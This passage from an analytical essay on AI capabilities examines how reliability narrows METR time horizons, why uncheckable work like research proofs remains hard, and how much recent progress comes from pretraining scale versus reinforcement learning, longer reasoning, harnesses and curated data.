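A rough calculation suggests how much further the horizon would shrink at higher reliability. METR's method assumes that the odds of success change as a power of task length, which gives

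$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the 50% horizon. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80% make k about 0.57. The same curve then gives a little over an hour at 90% and less than four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report these last two figures, and extending a fitted curve so far is risky. But they show why a model can complete an impressive two-day project and still be a poor choice for unsupervised work in which every detail has to be right.

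METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it gives the horizon for Mythos Preview as a lower bound. If the true value is higher, the gap between the horizons for usual and reliable success is even wider. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

### Work that no program can mark

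An automatic checker improves the results a user gets from a model without changing the model. Suppose one in ten of a model's proofs is correct and the rest contain hidden errors. If the checker is reliable, the user can run the model until a proof passes, instead of having someone check each proof by hand.

Much of the evidence that language models can do exact work comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check, partly because researchers choose such tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, for example, describes a set of open mathematical problems, each designed so that a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution. Such tests measure real ability, but they leave out work where the hard part is recognising a correct answer.

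In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The company first claimed that the model had probably solved six problems, then withdrew one (eWeek, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*), so its own staff had evidently accepted a proof that did not hold up.

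Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

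Code gives an agent constant feedback, because it either runs or fails with an error message. The agent gets no similar signal when it chooses an uninformative experiment or draws a conclusion its results don't support. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents make these mistakes. The judges had also already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please.

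## How much of that performance comes from scale alone

When a leading AI system of late 2026 produces a correct proof, its size is only one possible reason. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually answered immediately, using what it had learned from predicting text and from a fairly small amount of further training. Developers of the newer systems also select the training data and generate some of it, train the model on tasks that a program can grade, and teach it to reason at length before it answers. They then connect it to tools through a harness, the software that controls the model's input, which programs it can run and what earlier information it can look up.

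Whether each change counts as scaling depends on what "alone" excludes:

| Change since 2023 | Strict reading | Looser reading | Loosest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, and more text of the same kind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curated and synthetic data | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long written reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and harnesses | No | No | Yes |

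The effect of more data is hard to isolate, because a developer who collects more text will usually also filter it differently. Developers can also scale up any of these methods once they have it, so someone who says that scaling still works may mean reinforcement learning, while someone who says it has stalled may mean pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

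### GPT-4.5, a bigger model without the new training

The closest thing to a public test of pretraining alone is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was much larger than GPT-4 and had no training in long reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose its size, but Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* guesses that it had five times GPT-4's parameters and twice the data, and so about ten times the compute. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had early access, gives the same factor of ten in notes quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*.

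GPT-4.5 was poorly received. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports that two former employees said OpenAI had meant the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the expected improvement across the board. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, the company's standard model. It did much better than GPT-4o on general knowledge questions, but early users found it weaker at mathematics, coding and logic than smaller models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1.

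This is roughly what the experiments on storage would predict. A larger network has room for more facts, and Interconnects highlights a huge gain on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But long calculations need steps that GPT-4.5 had not learned to write out. Karpathy also recalled that even with GPT-4, people at a hackathon struggled to find prompts that it clearly answered better than its predecessor. If a larger model mostly gains thousands of rarely used details, people who try a few dozen prompts may not notice much.

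It is also debatable whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the trend. With the re-estimated constants of the scaling law, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, and a hundred times removes about 56%. A reader commenting on a repost of Ord's essay *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* argued similarly that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had taken a hundredfold increase, so nobody should have expected as much from a tenfold one. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolated from the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters and were released by Meta within eight months. It found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected for its compute, or slightly better.

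Pretraining still worked, but other methods, not only long reasoning, had become cheaper ways to improve on the tasks people were measuring. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model that did not use long reasoning either. If he is right, better data or other training more than made up for Claude's smaller size. Part of the gap may be due to GPT-4.5's age, since its knowledge ended in 2023 and OpenAI had probably finished training it long before the release.

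### GPT-5 on less compute, GPT-6 on more

Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times the training compute of the previous one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, which is everything that happens to a model after pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning techniques then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining with $2 million of the old. Epoch calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate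 from limited data and notes that it varies by benchmark. It presumably doesn't hold for obscure facts.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models came from post-training alone, because OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Other developers also built capable models with modest pretraining. *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives an outsider's estimate that a later version of R1 used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

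If these estimates are about right, they are strong evidence that recent progress did not come mainly from bigger pretraining runs. But they count only each model's final training run. Epoch points out that a large model can generate training data for a small one, and asks whether the small model's total should include the large one's compute. According to Interconnects, OpenAI probably used GPT-4.5 to help train its other models. Some of the performance of small models may therefore come from the compute used to train larger ones.

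Epoch also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training, and this seems to have happened. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing.

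The number of chips alone doesn't determine how much compute went into pretraining, which also depends on how long the run lasted, how efficiently it used the chips and how much of it was reinforcement learning. OpenAI credits years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but its announcement gives neither the model's size nor a breakdown of the compute. Astra's results are consistent with pretraining having had either a large or a small effect.

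### How much comes from longer answers

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains a model gets through reinforcement learning from those it gets by writing more during inference, when the trained model is run. He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason for a longer or shorter time, and assumed that Anthropic had trained it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (You's "3.6").

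Ord plotted the newer model's accuracy against the number of tokens it generated. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic token axis, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as many tokens. He then extended the line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the two models at that length is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

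| Test | Gain from training, in percentage points | Further gain from longer answers | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same two models and estimated that the split between training and reasoning was about half and half. To measure the effect of training alone, they turned off the newer model's reasoning. They noted that it still wrote about twice as much as the older model, and Ord counts that extra length separately.

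Neither split is quite as meaningful as it looks, because the benefit of training depends on how much the model writes, and vice versa. Suppose a farmer doubles the length of a 10-by-10-metre plot and triples its width, enlarging it from 100 to 600 square metres. The width accounts for 400 of the 500 extra square metres if the length changes first, but only 200 if the width changes first. Ord in effect adds the training first, at a length where it helps little. If he had started by letting the older model write 30 times as much, it would probably not have improved greatly, and most of the credit would have gone to the training that taught the newer model to use the extra length.

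His percentages also cover only one step, from a pretrained model to a February 2025 reasoning model. They assign no share to pretraining, so they don't show that 82% of recent AI progress comes from inference.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, roughly 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the gain from training was about half as large, matching the gain from inference would take two successive 100-fold increases in training compute, or 10,000-fold in total.

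Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this ratio is general. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the slopes were estimated from only a few points. Slopes can also differ a lot between training methods. In one study at much smaller scale, performance improved more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another. The factor of 10,000 may therefore mostly reflect how OpenAI did reinforcement learning in 2024.

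Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. Suppose a model spends $2 on work that would cost $100 to have done by a person, and a newer model spends $20 on work that would cost $1,000. The newer model spends ten times as much, but both spend 2% of the human cost. If the newer model had spent $200, some of its success would have come from using more inference relative to the size of the task. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such an increase, but this remains a conjecture because its graphs use invented data.

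These objections are mainly about cost, and Epoch accepts the part of Ord's argument that matters most here. Reinforcement learning helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer outputs. It doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass, which agrees with the theory of fixed-depth networks. If "alone" is read strictly, scale explains little of the improvement that reasoning models brought to long, exact work.

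### One model, two harnesses

A cleaner comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out by acting in them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own context management. The model was the same in both cases, so changing the software around it removed nearly all of the shortfall. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings, neither aimed specifically at ARC-AGI-3.

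OpenAI's description of Codex, its programming tool, suggests why context management can matter so much. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the software used to replace earlier work with a summary. Each summary could drop a detail, such as why an attempted repair had failed. Astra can now keep notes and search the earlier text. A player who has to discover the rules of a game also needs to remember exactly what happened after each move. If the summary leaves that out, the model will appear to have missed a detail that the harness discarded.

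The network still accounts for much of the score. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, less than half of Astra's result on the standard harness. The comparison isolates the effect of the harness, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much of the difference between the models comes from size and how much from reinforcement learning or data.

### How fast the same result gets cheaper

If scale were all that mattered, a fixed level of performance would always need about the same amount of compute. It needs less every year, and the estimates of how much less vary widely:

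| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Price of reaching a given capability, according to Epoch AI | 5–10 times |
| Cost of reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, April to December 2025, also from Epoch | about 5 times, if the pace held for a year |
| Parameters needed for a given level of performance, according to the densing law | about 11 times |
| Parameters needed for a given score on Li's obscure facts | at most about 1.8 times |

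The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A fall in price reflects cheaper chips and more efficient software for running the models, as well as better training. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months.

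Most of the range reflects the kind of detail involved. Developers have found ways to make a network of a given size reason much better, but not to make it recall many more facts, such as people's birthplaces. Epoch also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones. These small models seem more brittle outside the tests.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running a range of benchmarks. They found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

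### Better data instead of a bigger network

Better data probably explains a good deal of these savings. An ordinary web crawl contains few new proofs, security exploits or complete records of how someone carried out a research project. Developers therefore pay specialists to produce such work, often with their reasoning written out, and use existing models to generate more.

The quantization model gives a rough idea of how much this can save. Suppose again that α is one third, so the usefulness of the kth skill is proportional to k<sup>−4/3</sup>. If a developer makes one rare skill c times as common in the data, its place in the order of learning moves from k to

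$$k' = k\,c^{-3/4}$$

With c at 100, the skill moves up by a factor of about 32, and a network with about a thirtieth of the parameters could learn it. This calculation relies on the model's doubtful assumption that all skills take up the same amount of space, and it holds only if the new examples teach the skill. But it suggests why a small recent model can beat a much larger old one at mathematics.

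This weakens the claim that scale alone is enough, because someone chose which details the small network could learn. Trained on the web crawl, the same network would have used its capacity on other things. But this doesn't show that scale is unnecessary, because developers can select data only for needs that someone has thought of. Synthetic data may also depend on a large model to write it, in which case the small network benefits from scale indirectly.

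### What the pretrained model contributes

Reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from because, with a plain pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only if some of its attempts succeed. Suppose training allows 64 independent attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once, while one that succeeds on 0.1% has only a 6% chance. The weaker model mostly gets no useful signal, a milder version of the problem a network faces when learning parity.

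According to Interconnects, one of the main results of DeepSeek's work on R1, and of later research, is that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models. Epoch suspects that below some number of parameters, no amount of imitation will give a model strong general ability to carry out tasks. It also notes that models have been getting better at reasoning within a single forward pass, that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause, and that further gains may require larger models.

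Transformer reported in July 2026 that most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, although reinforcement learning on checkable tasks accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

Scale is arguably the necessary base of these systems. Reinforcement learning and a good harness would not have turned a small network trained on a narrow range of text into Astra, and OpenAI's return to very large training runs suggests that the company still expects scale to improve its models. The case for scale is strongest for breadth, meaning the rare facts and skills that nobody thought to put into a training set.

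The other fair reading is that scale is one of several ingredients, and its separate effect in the newest models remains unmeasured. The harness comparison changed one thing at a time, but no public comparison isolates Astra's size in the same way. To test the effect of size properly, developers would train networks of several sizes on the same data, with the same reinforcement learning, harness and token limit, and record which kinds of error disappear. They could then keep the size fixed and vary the data. Ord says that people at the leading companies could easily separate the effects of training and inference in their own models. Only they have the models and computing power to do the same for size.
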